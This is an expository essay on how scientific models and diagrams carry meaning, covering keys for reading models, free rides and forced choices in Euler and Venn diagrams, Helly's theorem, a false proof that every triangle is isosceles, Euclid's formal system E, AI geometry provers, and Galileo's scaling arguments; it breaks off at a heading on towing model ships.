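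Some keys are pure conventions. The designers of the Underground map chose red for the Central line and could have chosen another colour. Passengers only have to learn this choice, and no evidence could show it to be false. Nguyen and Frigg's book puts litmus paper, which turns red in acid, in the same group. That seems wrong, because chemists did not choose the colour that acid turns litmus and could not change it. Anyone who reads litmus paper relies on a fact about litmus, which chemists can check with solutions of known acidity.

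The factor for the wing mirror and the rule about drift also rest on facts, so they can be wrong. A map's scale is partly a convention, because the cartographer chooses it, but how well it works depends on the survey and the projection. One way to test any such key is to see whether someone can state it in advance and apply it to new cases. The formula for the mirror applies to cars at any distance, unlike the special rule for Queensway and Bayswater, which covers only one gap.

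A model's most frequent users are usually the ones who know its key. Frigg and Nguyen insist that an unwritten key is still a key. This is plausible for a model with a long history, whose users have seen it succeed and fail, but less reassuring for a new model or for a reader from outside the field. Textbook illustrators know that the shading on a drawing of the Earth marks night, but some students in Lee's experiment seem to have taken it as an explanation of winter.

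Even an agreed key does not make a conclusion true, as Contessa's distinction between valid and sound inferences implies. Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, uses Frigg and Nguyen's terms for much the same distinction, *derivational* and *factual correctness*. Sartori's example is the mathematician Vito Volterra's model of fish in the Adriatic. Fishing there fell sharply during the First World War, and predatory fish became a larger share of the population. In the model, the numbers of prey, V, and predators, P, change at the rates

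dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply, a measures how readily predators catch them, b measures how much each catch adds to the number of predators, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, averaging m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. Fishing that removes both species at rate f lowers r by f and raises m by f. The averages become (m + f)/(ab) and (r − f)/a, so there are more prey and fewer predators. When fishing stops, the proportion of predators rises, as it did in the Adriatic.

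A literal reader would conclude that heavier fishing always leaves more prey in the sea, and that prey die only when a predator or a fishing boat catches them. Sartori reports that Nguyen prefers a weaker translation, that fishing makes the ratio of prey to predators more susceptible to rising. This claim follows from the equations and the key, so it is derivationally correct. Checking whether it is true of the Adriatic requires evidence about the fish. Scientists have also changed the model's assumptions to see whether the result still holds.

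### Elgin's reply

Elgin accepts that she should have written that models are not *literally* true, and grants that they might be figuratively true. But she doubts that figurative truth can replace literal truth so easily, because joining two literal truths with "and" always produces another literal truth, while joining two figurative truths may not produce another figurative one. For example, physicists sometimes describe the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid and sometimes, in Elgin's words, as having "a rigid shell". Each description may be figuratively true, but it is hard to see how the nucleus could be both.

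This objection works against the untranslated descriptions but is weaker against the claims a key produces. Physicists use the liquid-drop model to explain how the energy holding a nucleus together varies with its size. They use the shell model, whose shells are energy levels, to explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. Both claims can be literally true at once. But to separate them, a physicist has to know what each model is good for, and neither model contains that information.

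Elgin's other objection is more serious. She agrees that users often have to learn how to read a model, but she does not require a key, because users sometimes discover things from a model that nobody anticipated. If reading a model meant only knowing the correlations in a key, it would be hard to explain such discoveries.

A general key can produce surprising results, since a map's scale gives distances that no one has measured. But it does not specify which features to look at. Alfred Wegener noticed on a world map that the coasts of South America and Africa would fit together, and began to suspect that the continents had once been joined. No map's key links matching coastlines to a shared past. This supports Elgin's view of discovery, but the match could also have been a coincidence. Wegener looked for evidence in rocks and fossils, and most geologists did not accept that continents move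 until the 1960s, after studies of the sea floor. Noticing an unexpected feature of a model does not establish whether it is a discovery or an artifact.

Elgin thinks scientists are entitled to use a false model when its departure from the truth does not matter. Frigg and Nguyen include "negligible" in the key. On either view, a biologist has to find out whether drift matters in the population under study.

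### Inference without a key

Frigg and Nguyen use the key to explain how people can reason from a model to its target. *Inferentialists* instead take this reasoning as basic. In the best-known version, which Nguyen and Frigg's book attributes to Mauricio Suárez, a model represents a target if people direct it at that target and it allows competent, informed users to draw specific conclusions about the target. Suárez does not think a general theory should explain further how models allow this. He compares his view with theories that say there is nothing deep to say about what truth is.

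Contessa objected that this makes reasoning with models as mysterious as soothsaying. For the Underground map, at least, we can explain why the reasoning works, because its designers preserved the connections between stations but not the distances. A competent passenger is one who knows this, so the word "competent" covers much of what Frigg and Nguyen put in the key.

Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord proposed a fuller version in 2022. As Sartori describes it, a model represents a target if it yields justified answers to questions about the target. This justification requires scientists to interpret the model's elements, derive the conclusion correctly, make suitable measurements, know of no facts that defeat the inference, and answer a relevant question.

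Sartori objects that scientists often use a model to represent something before they have any such justification. In 1948, Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed the steady-state model, which explained the expansion of the universe without a Big Bang. Cosmologists developed it for almost twenty years without knowing whether its predictions were right. It was a model of the universe throughout that time, although most cosmologists gave it up after Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected, in 1964, faint microwave radiation that the model ruled out.

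The example is a good reason not to define representation in terms of justified conclusions, but it does not count against using the five requirements to judge when a conclusion deserves belief. The measurements and defeating facts in those requirements have to come from outside the model. Frigg and Nguyen agree that a user cannot establish from the model alone that its target has the features claimed for it. The two sides disagree about what representation is, but both hold that the user needs theory or evidence to find out whether a translated result is true.

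A key printed on the model still has to be checked. A manufacturer could engrave "objects in mirror are closer than they appear" on a flat wing mirror, and a driver who believed it would judge every car to be closer than it was. To find out whether the warning was true, the driver would have to check the shape of the glass or turn round and look at the road.

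## What a diagram asserts because of how it has to be drawn

A diagram can mislead even a reader who has the right key, because it may be impossible to draw only what one knows. Marks on a flat page are subject to spatial constraints. For example, if name A is to the left of B, and B is to the left of C, then A must be to the left of C, whatever the names stand for. Barwise and Shimojima attribute both the convenience of diagrams and some of their errors to such constraints.

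### Free rides and forced choices

Shimojima, in *Sketching Formal Semantics of Graphical Meaning Derivation*, uses the example of a race. The runners never tie, and someone records the result by writing their names in a row with the winner on the left. Suppose there are three runners, and we learn that Jon beat Ken and that Ken beat Bob. Only one row fits:

Jon, Ken, Bob

Jon's name is to the left of Bob's, so we can see that Jon beat Bob. Writing down the two premises also put this conclusion on the page, so we didn't have to work it out. Barwise and Shimojima call this a *free ride*. It is reliable here because "to the left of" and "finished ahead of" obey the same constraint.

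Now suppose we learn only that Jon beat Ken and that Jon beat Bob. Two rows fit:

Jon, Ken, Bob

Jon, Bob, Ken

Suppose we know that Jon beat Ken and that Jon beat Bob, but not whether Ken beat Bob. We can say this in two sentences, "Jon beat Ken" and "Jon beat Bob", and leave the order of Ken and Bob open. If we instead show the results by writing the names in a row, we have to put either Ken or Bob ahead of the other. Barwise and Shimojima call this forced choice an "overdetermined alternative". Anyone who sees only a row with Ken ahead will conclude that Ken beat Bob, which may be false.

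One solution is to draw every row that fits what we know and believe only what they all show. In both rows above, Jon is first. But the number of rows grows quickly. If we know only that Jon won a race between five people, there are 24 rows to draw.

Free rides and forced choices can have the same cause. Shimojima's *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off* shows this with a table of six printers and six functions, where a circle in a cell means that the printer has the function and a blank means that it doesn't. Someone who fills in the rows for three printers can see at a glance that none of them has the second function, because that part of the column is blank. This is a free ride, and it depends on every cell having a meaning. But because every cell has a meaning, the table can't be used to record only that exactly two printers have the first function. Whoever fills it in has to choose which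 two, and also decide the other 30 cells, which means picking one of about 16 billion tables that fit the same fact.

As long as there are no ties, the race and the row of names obey the same constraints, so one of the possible rows is always correct. If Ken and Bob can tie, the correct result may be missing from the rows, because every row puts one of them ahead. Drawing every row then no longer helps, because a careful reader who believes whatever is true in all of them will conclude that there was no tie, even if there was one.

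### Four exams

Diagrams of sets, which Leonhard Euler popularised in the 18th century, can fail in the same way, but the failure is much harder to notice. To show that all spiders are arachnids, we draw the circle for spiders inside the circle for arachnids. To show that no arachnid is an insect, we draw the circle for insects apart from the circle for arachnids. The circle for insects is then also apart from the circle for spiders, so without adding anything, we can also see that no spider is an insect. Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima use an example of this form in *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information* to explain the advantage of Euler diagrams over formulas.

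Suppose we also take an overlap between circles to mean that the sets have a member in common. Lemon and Pratt (1997), in *Logical and Diagrammatic Reasoning*, show that this natural key leads to false conclusions with as few as four sets. In their example, students have enrolled for exams in algebra, biology, chemistry and divinity, and for any three of these subjects, some student is taking all three. Does it follow that some student is taking all four? It doesn't, as four students are enough to show:

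A = {1, 2, 3}

B = {1, 2, 4}

C = {1, 3, 4}

D = {2, 3, 4}

There are four exams, in algebra, biology, chemistry and divinity, and each of four students takes a different three. Any three exams have a student in common, but no student takes all four.

A diagram of this might use circles, ovals or other *convex* shapes, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Helly's theorem implies that if every three of four convex regions on a page have a point in common, then all four do. The diagram therefore has to show an overlap between all four exams, and a reader will conclude that someone is taking all of them.

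The proof for four regions is short. For each student, mark a point that lies in the regions for all three of that student's exams. There are two ways the four points can be arranged:

- The points may be the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Each region contains three of the corners, and any three corners include both ends of a diagonal. Since the region is convex, it contains that whole diagonal, including the point where the two diagonals cross. All four regions therefore contain the crossing point.
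- One point may lie inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. Suppose it is student 4's point. The algebra region contains the points for students 1, 2 and 3, so it contains the whole triangle, including student 4's point. That point was already in the other three regions, so it is in all four.

In the first arrangement, every student's point is in the right place, but the diagram has an overlap in the middle that shouldn't be there. In the second, the diagram shows student 4 taking algebra, which is false.

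Someone who suspected that the overlap was an accident of drawing could redraw the diagram with different circles, but would get the same overlap every time. This makes the false conclusion look like a free ride. Lemon and Pratt argue that geometry forces the circles to overlap even though logic doesn't require it.

The drawing also doesn't show which premises the overlap depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) retells the example and states the theorem correctly, but omits one of the four premises, the one about A, B and D. The other three are not enough, because we could draw A, B and D so that each pair overlaps but no point lies in all three, and put a large circle for C around them. The entry's figure still looks right because its four circles have a common overlap.

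Lemon and Pratt report, on informal evidence, that people given the exam problem in words don't typically conclude that someone takes all four exams. If people solve it with mental pictures, those pictures probably aren't convex regions that they read literally.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to allow other shapes. A flat ring can be cut into four quarters, one for each student. Each exam then covers three of the quarters, in a C shape, and no area belongs to all four exams. This diagram is accurate but hard to read, because the outlines of the exams share edges for most of their length and a reader has to trace each one to see where it goes.

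Bent shapes also have a limit. Lemon and Pratt's second example has nine musicians, who can be arranged in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Alison (A) | Brian (B) | Cornelia (C) |
| D | E | Fiona (F) |
| G | H | Ian (I) |

Nine musicians are arranged in a three-by-three grid, with Cornelia, Fiona and Ian in the last column. The three musicians in each row play some piece together, and so do the three in each of the first two columns. In the last column, each pair plays together. Musicians who share neither a row nor a column never play together. This leaves open whether Cornelia, Fiona and Ian ever play as a trio. But if each musician is drawn as one connected region of any shape, and regions overlap where musicians play together, those three regions can't all overlap at one place.

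The reason is the same as in the old puzzle of connecting three houses to gas, water and electricity without crossing any lines. If Cornelia, Fiona and Ian had a common point, then each of the three rows and three columns would have one. Each musician's region would connect a row's common point to a column's, which makes the nine lines of the puzzle. The puzzle has no solution on a flat page, so the regions of two musicians who never play together would have to overlap. Unlike the exam diagram, which adds an overlap that needn't exist, this one rules out a trio that may well exist.

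As far as Lemon and Pratt know, regions in one piece are safe for up to eight sets, and convex regions for up to three. They know of no limit for regions in several pieces, but they think a system with so few constraints would hardly count as diagrammatic.

Another solution is to keep the circles but change what an overlap means. In Stapleton and colleagues' version of Euler diagrams, an overlap may be empty, and a diagram makes a claim only by leaving an overlap out. Four overlapping circles then make no claim about who takes which exams. This removes the false conclusion, but it also removes the premises, because the diagram can no longer show that anyone takes algebra, biology and chemistry.

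Helly's theorem causes a problem under this key too. To show that nobody takes all four exams, we have to draw four regions with no common overlap. If the regions are convex, the theorem implies that some three of them have no common overlap either. The diagram would then mean that nobody takes all three of those exams, which is false. Stapleton and colleagues avoid this by defining a diagram as a list of areas, whether or not it can be drawn with circles. Their results about such diagrams are correct, but anyone drawing one still has to find shapes that work.

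The logician John Venn's solution, published in 1881, was to draw every possible overlap first and then shade the empty ones. Charles Peirce later added an "x" to mark an area that has something in it, and a line between two x's to mean that at least one of the two areas does. To show the four students correctly, we shade the area common to all four exams and put an x in each of the four areas inside exactly three. Helly's theorem still requires us to draw the common area, but the shading marks it as empty. Shimojima notes that Venn diagrams keep many free rides without forcing many choices.

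The drawback of Venn diagrams is that readers have to learn more rules and look at more areas. One circle inside another in an Euler diagram looks like one set inside another, whereas in a Venn diagram the two circles overlap and the reader has to remember that shading means "empty". The number of areas doubles with each new set, so four sets need 16, including the one outside every shape. Four circles can't produce more than 14, so Venn diagrams for four sets use ellipses or other shapes.

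Partial knowledge makes the diagram more crowded. The exam premises don't rule out a student who takes all four, so to draw only the premises, we need two linked x's for each premise, one in the area for exactly three exams and one in the area common to all four. That makes eight x's, four of them in the common area. Peirce replaced the shading with an "o" so that a line could connect any two claims. One of his diagrams uses eight symbols and four lines to express a single statement about two sets: either A lies wholly inside B and the two share a member, or they share no members and B has a member outside A. Peirce complained of its "great complexity".

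### Proving that a diagram system is sound

The false conclusion about the exams came from one rule, which let readers infer a common member from any overlap, so it doesn't show that diagrams can never count as proofs. Logicians call a system *sound* if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and *complete* if they can reach every conclusion that follows from the premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sun-Joo Shin proved in 1994 that two improved versions of Peirce's diagrams were sound and complete. Shin brought back Venn's shading and kept Peirce's linked x's. The more powerful version also lets a line join whole diagrams, so two simple ones can replace Peirce's tangle of eight symbols.

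Such a proof requires an exact list of the features that carry meaning. In Shin's systems, these are which closed curves an area is inside, whether it is shaded, and where the x's and lines are. The size of a circle means nothing, so nobody may infer anything from it. The system also needs a rule for every permitted change to a diagram and a definition of what makes a diagram true.

One of Euler's examples shows how this works. The premises are that no A is B and that some C is A, and the conclusion is that some C is not B. Euler needed three separate diagrams for the premises, because they leave several possible relations between B and C. Shin needs only one, with three overlapping circles:

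1. Shade both parts of the overlap between A and B, the part inside C and the part outside it.
2. The overlap between A and C also has two parts, one inside B and one outside it. Put an x in each and join them with a line.
3. One x is now in a shaded area, so erase it. The remaining x is inside C and outside B, which is the conclusion.

Proving that the third step is sound requires showing that it works for any sets. The line means that at least one of the two areas has a member, and the shading means that the first area has none. The second area must therefore have one, so erasing the first x can't turn a true diagram into a false one. If every rule passes this test, any chain of steps that follows the rules is also sound. The rule about overlaps fails because, in the case of the four students, it leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

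Peirce had already proposed rules for changing diagrams, but according to the encyclopedia, he did not clearly distinguish a diagram's form from its meaning. Without that distinction, he could not show that his rules were correct or find out whether he needed more. Later logicians made the distinction for Euclid's figures.

The soundness proof is about the diagrams but is not itself a diagram. It covers every diagram that the rules allow and every choice of sets, while a single Venn diagram concerns only the sets that its circles represent. Shin's more powerful system is equivalent to a branch of logic that deals with the properties of things but not with relations between them, so it can't express the claim that one diagram follows from another. This is not a special weakness of diagrams, since logicians also prove the soundness of systems of written formulas from outside those systems.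 But a student with only correctly drawn Venn diagrams could not learn from them that the rule for erasing an x is safe and the rule about overlaps is not.

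## Which facts may be taken from a geometric figure

The circles in a Venn diagram stand for sets, so readers learn to ignore their size. In a geometric figure, drawn lines stand for lines and drawn angles for angles, and it is less clear which of their features one may use in a proof. Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook of about 300 BC, relies on figures throughout. Mathematicians treated it as a model of rigour for two thousand years, but in the nineteenth century many came to see its use of figures as a weakness. A well-known false proof shows why relying on figures can be a problem.

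### A proof that every triangle is isosceles

An isosceles triangle has two equal sides. To "prove" that every triangle is isosceles, take any triangle ABC and draw the line that bisects the angle at A. Then draw the perpendicular bisector of BC, which crosses BC at its midpoint at a right angle. Call the point where these two lines meet O. Finally, draw perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC, and call their feet P and Q. The usual figure shows O inside the triangle, P between A and B, and Q between A and C. The proof has four steps:

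1. Triangles APO and AQO have equal angles at A, right angles at P and Q, and the side AO in common. They are therefore congruent (identical in shape and size), so AP = AQ and OP = OQ.
2. Every point on the perpendicular bisector of BC is equally far from B and C, so OB = OC.
3. Triangles OPB and OQC have right angles at P and Q, equal longest sides OB and OC, and equal sides OP and OQ. They are also congruent, so PB = QC.
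4. Adding equal lengths gives AP + PB = AQ + QC, so AB = AC.

Both congruences are correct. The error is in the last step, because AQ + QC equals AC only if Q lies between A and C.

Suppose AB is 6 and AC is 4. P and Q are the same distance from A, which we can call x. The distance from P to B is the difference between 6 and x, and the distance from Q to C is the difference between 4 and x. These are equal by step 3, so x must be 5. P is therefore inside AB, but Q is beyond C:

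AB = AP + PB = 5 + 1 = 6

AC = AQ − QC = 5 − 1 = 4

Coordinates confirm this for a triangle with a right angle at A. If A is at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (0, 4), then O is at (5, 5), and the feet are at (5, 0) and (0, 5). OB and OC are both √26.

It is tempting to blame the figure for putting O inside the triangle, when it is really outside. But moving O outside is not enough to stop the proof. If someone draws P beyond B and Q beyond C, then subtracting equal lengths gives AB = AC again. The proof fails because exactly one foot lies on its side of the triangle. This happens whenever AB and AC differ, because both feet are at a distance from A equal to the average of the two sides. (If AB and AC are equal, the two bisectors are the same line, so they don't fix a point O.)

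### Exact and co-exact facts

In *The Euclidean Diagram*, the philosopher Ken Manders divides the claims in Euclid's proofs into two kinds. *Exact* facts include equal lengths and right angles, and the slightest redrawing of a figure can change them. *Co-exact* facts concern what lies inside what, which lines cross, and the order of points along a line, and they survive small distortions. Manders found that Euclid takes exact facts only from the text of the proof, but often takes co-exact facts from the figure.

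Euclid's first proposition is an example. To construct an equilateral triangle on a segment ab, Euclid draws one circle centred on a through b, and another centred on b through a. The point c where they cross is the third corner. He proves that the three sides are equal, since they are all radii of the circles. But as *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024) points out, he never proves that the circles cross. The reader sees it in the figure, and would see it even if the circles were drawn imprecisely.

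Old manuscripts of the *Elements* fit this account. The historian Ken Saito reports that they often show a rectangle or even a square where the proposition concerns any parallelogram, and an isosceles or right-angled triangle where it concerns any triangle. Anyone who inferred equal lengths from these figures would often have drawn false conclusions. The manuscripts are only indirect evidence of Euclid's own practice, because nobody knows what the original figures looked like.

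Some co-exact facts can't be taken from a figure. For example, two lines are parallel if they never meet, however far we extend them, and no page is large enough to show this. Euclid therefore states in the text that lines are parallel.

The false isosceles proof follows Manders's rule about exact facts. It derives every equality from the text and takes only the order of A, Q and C from the figure. This order is a co-exact fact, and it is wrong in the figure. How much distortion a co-exact fact can survive depends on the figure. In the right-angled triangle with sides of 6 and 4, someone who drew everything else correctly would have to tilt the perpendicular bisector by more than 22 degrees to bring O inside the triangle. If the sides were 6 and 5.8, a tilt of 3 degrees would put O well inside, because the two bisectors are nearly parallel and a small error moves their crossing point a long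 way.

Manders accordingly adds that the construction has to control the figure. A triangle drawn carefully with a ruler and compass would show Q beyond C. But an accurate figure shows only one triangle, and some of its co-exact features may be accidents. Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008) give a simple example in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*. Points a and b lie on a line L, points c and d lie on opposite sides of L, and the line through c and d crosses L at e. Any correct figure shows e between c and d. The figure may also show e between a and b, but only because of where a and b happened to be placed. If the figure is a symmetrical cross, the two facts look the same on the page. Readers can tell which one is reliable only if they know how the figure was constructed.

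When a construction allows more than one arrangement, a proof must consider each case. In the isosceles proof, if both feet lie on their sides of the triangle, or neither does, then AB = AC. If only one does, the sides differ by twice PB. The argument therefore proves that either AB = AC or exactly one of the two feet lies on its side.

In an 1894 lecture that the philosopher Jesse Norman quotes, the mathematician David Hilbert called figures a fruitful way to discover theorems, but held that a theorem is proved only when the proof is "completely independent of the diagram".

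### A formal system for Euclid's proofs

Avigad and colleagues wanted to explain why mathematicians had used Euclid's figures for so long with so little disagreement about what followed from them. Their system, E, sets out exactly which facts a proof may take from a figure.

An earlier system by Nathaniel Miller required a separate case for every arrangement that a construction could produce. It was sound, but the number of cases could explode, and Euclid's proofs contain no such exhaustive lists. In E, the "diagram" is not a drawing at all. It is the list of co-exact facts that the construction guarantees, together with their direct consequences. A proof in E can use four main kinds of step:

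| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Construction | If two circles cross, let c be a point where they cross. |
| Diagrammatic | If two points are on the same side of a line, so is every point between them. |
| Metric | If one length is less than another, adding the same length to both keeps it less. |
| Transfer | If b is between a and c, then ab + bc = ac. |

E's diagrammatic rules fill the gap in Euclid's first proposition. Each circle passes through the centre of the other, so a is inside one circle and on the second, and b is on the first and inside the second. One of these rules is that two circles in this position cross.

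The rules also show where the isosceles proof fails. Concluding that AQ + QC = AC requires the transfer rule, which applies only if Q is between A and C, and the construction doesn't guarantee that.

A direct consequence is a fact that a chain of diagrammatic rules can reach without considering separate cases. The chain can also use the contrapositive of a rule. For example, if some point between a and c is not on a's side of a line, then c is not on a's side either. If a fact follows both when e is on a line and when it is not, the fact is certain, but in E we cannot read it off the diagram. The proof has to set out both cases, as Euclid often does.

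This restriction keeps reading a diagram manageable. Avigad and colleagues prove that a computer can check whether a claim is a direct consequence in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of points, lines and circles. Even so, ten points give about a thousand possible claims about which point is between which others.

"A Formal System for Euclid's Elements" also proves that E is sound and complete for ruler-and-compass constructions. E covers statements in which certain facts about points, lines and circles guarantee further facts or make it possible to construct new objects. Their conclusions can't contain "or", so the corrected isosceles theorem has to be reworded as "if AB and AC differ and P is between A and B, then Q is not between A and C".

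E is stricter than Euclid in places. In the second proposition of the *Elements*, Euclid assumes that a certain point is inside a circle, but E requires a short argument for it. Euclid often proves only the hardest case of a proposition, while E requires a proof of every case. Avigad and colleagues do not try to explain why people find it easier to check these facts with a figure in front of them.

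### What geometry provers check on a figure

Computer programs that prove geometry theorems also have to decide what to take from a figure. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It combines a language model, which suggests points to add, with an engine that deduces facts using rules and algebra. The program also calculates coordinates for all the points, which gives it a very accurate figure.

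*Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the engine and documented how it uses this figure. The engine has to derive equal lengths, equal angles and parallel lines. It does not derive whether points are on the same side, or whether the corners of two triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, but checks these numerically in the figure. It needs these checks because it measures angles between whole lines, and so can't distinguish the two angles at a crossing. *Newclid* also made the check on direction an explicit condition, whereas AlphaGeometry ran it in the code without showing it in the proofs.

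A newer prover, *Euclid-Omni* (2026), makes a similar division. It takes from the figure which points are between others, which are on the same side of a line, and which are not collinear. It often has to prove that points are collinear, since this is an exact fact.

A numerical figure can also rule out false conclusions before the program tries to prove them. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system by the company Harmonic that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. Its geometry engine first finds the rules whose conditions and conclusions are all true in the figure, and tries to prove only their conclusions. If AB and AC measured 6 and 4 in the figure, the engine would never try to prove that AB = AC.

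For a figure with randomly chosen coordinates, exact facts are safer to test than co-exact ones. Two lengths that don't have to be equal will almost never agree to ten decimal places. But the point e in the earlier example could easily fall between a and b by chance, and greater accuracy would not reveal that this was an accident.

This problem occurs in practice. Sicca and colleagues warn that random choices in drawing the figure can affect the numerical checks and change the proof, so their program records the choices to make its results repeatable. In a July 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the mathematician Joseph Myers quoted a more serious finding, that AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2009 Olympiad problem is correct or incorrect depending on a random choice by the software. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) notes that AlphaGeometry's engine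 has no formal proof of soundness.

Other researchers avoid the numerical figure by stating problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. *Euclean* (2026) describes a program that translates ordinary geometry problems into Lean and adds the assumptions people usually take from a figure, such as that the corners of a triangle do not lie on one line.

One of its examples shows how much the order of points can matter. HOW and BOW are different equilateral triangles with sides of 7, and DAH is an equilateral triangle with sides of 2. The points D, A and B lie on a line in that order, and the problem asks for the length of BA. H and B are on opposite sides of OW, so HB² = 147. H is √3 above the midpoint of DA, which is 1 from A. By Pythagoras's theorem,

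(BA + 1)² + 3 = 147

so BA is 11. If B were beyond D instead, the equation would contain BA − 1, and the answer would be 13. Every given length would be the same.

Supplying these assumptions correctly is difficult. When experts checked Euclean's translations of 180 problems, its first choice was right for 49%, and at least one of its top five was right for 73%. *MechGeo* (2026) reports that its prover, with two hours for each problem, proved 67 of 200 geometry statements in Lean. Some of the unproved statements were bad translations. Even human checkers found it hard to be sure that a translation included every assumption the original problem left unstated.

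### When the figure and the text conflict

Someone who accepts the isosceles proof relies too much on the figure. AI models that read images often seem to make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to what an image shows.

*ChitraMiti* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems in Bengali, includes a test of what models do when the figure and the text conflict. Researchers altered a figure's written description and left the geometry unchanged. A model that checks the description against the figure could notice the conflict.

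A drop in accuracy on such a test doesn't show whether a model followed the false text or was confused. *Words or Vision* (2025) uses a more informative measure, which compares the answer a model gives to both text and image with the answers it gives to each alone, in cases where those two answers differ. *ChitraMiti* paired false text with a true figure, while the isosceles proof pairs true premises with a false figure, so a model could fail one test and pass the other.

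Models appear to ignore what an image shows when they recognise it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on six famous optical illusions, including one in which two equal lines look unequal. On versions altered to reverse the correct answers, the models were right only 24% of the time and mostly gave the familiar answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception, scoring 66% on the altered images and 43% on the originals. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) likewise found that many models kept the same answer when the image changed.

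High scores on geometry tests don't show that a model uses the figures. The survey *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) notes that many tests include problems a model can solve from the text alone. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a study that presented the same mathematical problems as text, as images, or as both. The Qwen-3 models in the study did best with text alone.

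But leaving out the figure doesn't prevent errors about order. *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (2025) gave a language model only written descriptions. When angle BOD equaled BOA plus AOD, the model sometimes added BOD and BOA to get AOD. As in the isosceles proof, it had the order wrong, so it added where it should have subtracted.

Some geometry programs therefore combine the figure with the text. *Pi-GPS* (2025) uses the figure to settle ambiguities in the text. *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction* (2026) treats figures as rough, possibly misleading sketches and compares what it extracts from them with the text. If the text says that ABCD is a rectangle, the program adds the right angles and parallel sides, even if the figure doesn't show them.

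Figures that models draw can also mislead them. *Solving Is Not Drawing* (2026) tested models on 954 olympiad problems and found that they were better at solving a problem than at drawing a correct figure for it, even when they had the full solution. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) found that a bad figure can lead a model to take false steps, such as treating two triangles as similar when they are not. It suggests checking features such as right angles before the model uses the figure, and going back to the text if the figure may be wrong. A full check of this kind would catch the false isosceles figure, because if AB and AC differ, no drawing can put both feet on the sides of the triangle and also get the midpoint and all the stated angles right.

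## Scale models and other physical models

A small model of a ship or bridge can be misleading about the full-sized one, because weight, strength, friction and waves all change with size at different rates. Size makes no difference to a proof in geometry, because an isosceles triangle redrawn ten times as large is still isosceles.

### Galileo on large and small machines

Galileo opens *Two New Sciences* (1638) with this problem, in a passage that Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling* reproduces in English. The characters discuss an old workman's remark, made at the Venetian shipyard, that builders use larger scaffolding and bracing to launch a big ship because, unlike a small boat, it could break under its own weight. One character, Sagredo, doesn't believe that size could matter in this way. He argues that mechanics rests on geometry, and that the properties of circles and triangles don't change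 with size. So he concludes that if a small machine is strong enough, a large one with the same proportions should be too.

Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, replies that the larger machine is weaker in proportion, even if the material is flawless. Scientific American's *388 Years Ago Galileo Worked Out Why Human Giants Can't Exist* explains that a beam breaks across its cross-section, so its strength grows with that area, while its weight grows with its volume. A beam that is ten times as large in every direction is 100 times as strong but weighs 1,000 times as much. Its own weight therefore puts ten times as much stress on the material.

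Salviati's example is a wooden rod that sticks out horizontally from a wall. Among rods of the same wood whose length is 100 times their thickness, only one size can just support itself. Every larger rod breaks, and every smaller one could carry extra weight. But Salviati also says that some machines, such as clocks, work better when they are larger. A small model can therefore make the full-size machine look either better or worse than it will be.

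An engineer who knows how stress changes with size can still learn about a large structure from a small one. A model bridge at a tenth of full size, in the same material, bears a tenth of the stress. Adding nine times the model's weight, spread evenly over it, brings the stress up to the full value. Soil engineers get the same effect by spinning models in a centrifuge. At ten times normal gravity, a model embankment 1 metre high presses on its base as hard as a real one 10 metres high.

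### Similarity laws

Whether Salviati's rod breaks depends on four quantities: its length L, the density of the wood ρ, the strength of gravity g, and the stress σ at which the wood breaks. They combine into one number,

ρgL/σ

This number is *dimensionless*. Its units cancel, so it has the same value in feet and pounds as in metres and kilograms. For a square rod 100 times as long as it is thick, the usual formula for bending gives a greatest stress of 300ρgL, so the rod breaks when ρgL/σ exceeds 1/300. Softwood has a density of about 500 kilograms per cubic metre and breaks at a stress of about 75 million newtons per square metre, so the largest such rod that could support itself would be roughly 50 metres long and half a metre thick.

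The physicist Edgar Buckingham published a general theorem about such numbers in 1914. Suppose that a physical law relates n quantities, and that their units are combinations of k independent ones, such as the kilogram, the metre and the second. We can then rewrite the law as a relation between n − k dimensionless numbers, π₁, π₂ and so on:

f(q₁, …, qₙ) = 0 becomes F(π₁, …, πₙ₋ₖ) = 0

For the rod, n is 4 and k is 3, which leaves one number. If there are several, and π₁ contains the quantity we want to know, we can usually write

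π₁ = Φ(π₂, …, πₙ₋ₖ)

If a model and its target obey the same law and have the same values of π₂ to πₙ₋ₖ, they also have the same value of π₁. This is a *similarity law*, a condition under which results from a physical model carry over to its target. Engineers don't need to know the function Φ, because they can find its value by testing the model. The model can be made of a different material from the target, which is why some physicists use flowing water to study the mathematics of black holes.

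*Turbulence Scale Effect in Distorted Models* distinguishes geometric similarity, in which all lengths have the same ratio, from kinematic similarity, which concerns motions, and dynamic similarity, which concerns forces. Sagredo assumed that geometric similarity guaranteed dynamic similarity.

Modellers have to choose which quantities to put on the list before they can use Buckingham's theorem, and choosing them takes a theory of the forces involved or experiments with models of several sizes. Surface tension, for example, hardly affects a ship but does affect a toy boat a few centimetres long. Someone who left it off the list would still get a set of dimensionless numbers, but matching them would not make the toy a reliable guide to the ship.

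### Towing a model ship

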